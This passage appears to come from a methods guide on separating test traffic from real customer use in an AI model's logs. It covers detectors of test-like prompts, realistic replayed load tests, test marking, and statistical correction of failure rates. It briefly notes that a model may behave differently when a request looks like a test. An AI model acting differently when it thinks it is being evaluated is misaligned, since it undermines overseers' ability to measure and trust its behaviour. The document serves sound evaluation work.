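The detector's 99% figure applies to traditional tests, many of which look like exams. When Williams and colleagues replayed real ChatGPT conversations, their detector flagged at most about 14% of the replays as tests, 2.6 times the rate at which it flagged real use. If the shop's 20,000 tests were replays of customers' requests, a detector like this would find at most 2,800 of them and miss at least 17,200. It would also flag 4,304 real requests by mistake.

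Tests this realistic are useful to developers because a model is less likely to behave differently in a test that looks like real use, and a load test is more informative about the service if its requests resemble the customers'. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) describes a load-testing tool that can replay recorded agent sessions or generate new ones. The developer sets the distribution of features such as the number of tokens and the length of tool-use loops. A theme gives each generated session coherent content, so that the model responds plausibly. An analyst who later found such a session in a log might be unable to tell from the text that it was a test.

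Test designers therefore can't rely on anyone to identify a realistic test afterwards. The program needs to mark most such tests when it sends them, in a place the model can't see, such as a test credential or a signed header. If the mark is lost, the sender's records may help. The load-testing tool derives all its random choices from a *seed*, a starting number that produces the same choices each time it is used. A team that kept the seed could regenerate the test prompts and search the log for them. If a test replayed a customer's request, the log may contain both the original and the copy, and the later one is usually the test.

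This works only for the shop's own tests. An outside researcher who sends the assistant realistic claims through the public website won't mark them as tests, so some tests will always remain in the log.

### Combining the evidence

The shop can combine all this evidence as follows:

1. Write down the rules for excluding records before looking at any failure rates, so that nobody can choose the rules that give the best result.
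2. Label a request as a test if it went to a test copy, used a test-only credential or had a valid signature from a test program.
3. Compare the remaining tags with each test program's own list of the requests it sent. An untagged request on a list is a test. A tagged request on no list may be a customer's.
4. Label a request as real if there is positive evidence for it, such as a bank record of a payment for the order, and nothing in the earlier steps contradicts it.
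5. Label everything else doubtful. Use addresses, behaviour and the detector's flags to decide which doubtful records people should read first.
6. Draw a random sample from the records that remain after the tests are out, and another from the records labelled as tests. Have people check both.

The people who check the samples need information from outside the log, such as the order history, the schedule of test runs or an engineer's memory of what she typed. If they read only the text, they will miss the same realistic tests that the detector missed.

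The sample of records labelled as tests shows whether any came from customers. After the travel agencies copied the shop's tag, 5,000 of the 23,000 tagged requests were real. A random sample of 400 would contain about 87 of them, enough to reveal the mislabelling. If a sample of 400 contains none, real requests probably make up less than about 0.75% of the tagged records.

### Estimating what remains

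Suppose the shop can identify tests only by their tags. It has removed 18,000 tagged tests, leaving 82,000 requests, of which 2,410 (2.94%) failed, as in the earlier example. The shop doesn't know that 2,000 of the remaining requests are also tests. Reviewers check 400 of the 82,000 at random and find that 10 are tests. The shop therefore estimates that about 2.5% of the remaining requests are tests, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4% to 4.5%, or about 1,100 to 3,700 tests.

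The shop can now rearrange the formula for a mixture of tests and real use to estimate the customers' failure rate:

real-use rate = (untagged rate − leftover share × leftover test rate) / (1 − leftover share)

The reviewers have measured the leftover share, but not how often the leftover tests fail. If none fail, the real-use failure rate is 2.94% / 0.975, or 3.0%. If all of them fail, it is (2.94% − 2.5%) / 0.975, or about 0.45%. In that case, the 2,050 leftover tests (2.5% of requests) would account for all but 360 of the 2,410 failures, and only those 360 would belong to customers.

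A failure rate of 100% would be unusual for routine checks, but possible. A monitoring program whose password has expired might fail on every request for weeks. At the top of the confidence interval, the leftover tests would outnumber the failures, so the log alone couldn't rule out a failure rate of zero in real use. Because failures are also a small share of the log, even a small share of leftover tests can make the failure rate almost meaningless.

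The reviewers can narrow the range by grading the tests they found, but ten tests are too few to determine the real-use rate. If all ten passed, the failure rate for leftover tests could be as high as about 28%. The real-use rate could then be anywhere from 2.3% to 3.0%, even if the leftover share were exactly 2.5%.

It is more efficient to check a sample of the failures. Suppose the reviewers take 400 of the 2,410 failures at random and find that two came from tests, or 0.5%. The estimate is then:

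real-use rate = untagged rate × (1 − share of failures that are tests) / (1 − share of requests that are tests)

This gives 2.94% × 0.995 / 0.975, or 3.0%. Even with both shares at the ends of their 95% intervals that change the result most, it stays between about 2.9% and 3.1%. By reading 800 records, the shop has narrowed the range from more than 2.5 percentage points to about 0.2. This calculation treats the 2.94% as exact. If that figure came from a sample or an imperfect grader, the shop would have to add that uncertainty too.

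### Reporting the result

A reader can't judge a failure rate from a filtered log without knowing what the filter removed. Suppose bank records confirm that 70,000 of the untagged requests are real, and 1,820 of these failed. The other 12,000 are doubtful, and 590 of them failed. The shop could report its month like this:

| Item | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Requests in the log | 100,000 |
| Removed because of a test tag | 18,000, of which 90 failed |
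| Failure rate without doubtful records | 1,820 of 70,000, or 2.6% |
| Failure rate with doubtful records | 2,410 of 82,000, or 2.94% |
| Leftover tests, from a hand check of 400 records | 2.5% (1.4% to 4.5%) |
| Failures that came from tests, from a hand check of 400 failures | 0.5% (0.1% to 1.8%) |
| Corrected failure rate for real use | 3.0% (2.9% to 3.1%) |

Comparing the failure rates with and without the doubtful records shows how much excluding them matters, but the true rate may not lie between the two. In this example the true rate is 3%, higher than both, because leaving out the doubtful records removes customers whom the assistant serves badly, while including them adds 2,000 tests that nearly always pass.

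The report should also state the exclusion rules in enough detail for someone else to apply them. Williams and colleagues do much of this for their ChatGPT data by naming the kinds of traffic they left out and giving the dates and approximate number of conversations for each model. They also say that their rates best represent the traffic that remained. The shop should add how many records each rule removed and how many of those were failures.

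If the shop changes a rule, it should recalculate earlier months under the new one. Otherwise, a change in the filter can look like a change in the assistant. The number removed is a useful warning even when the rules stay the same. When the travel agencies copied the tag, that number rose from 18,000 to 23,000, although the shop had run no more tests than usual.
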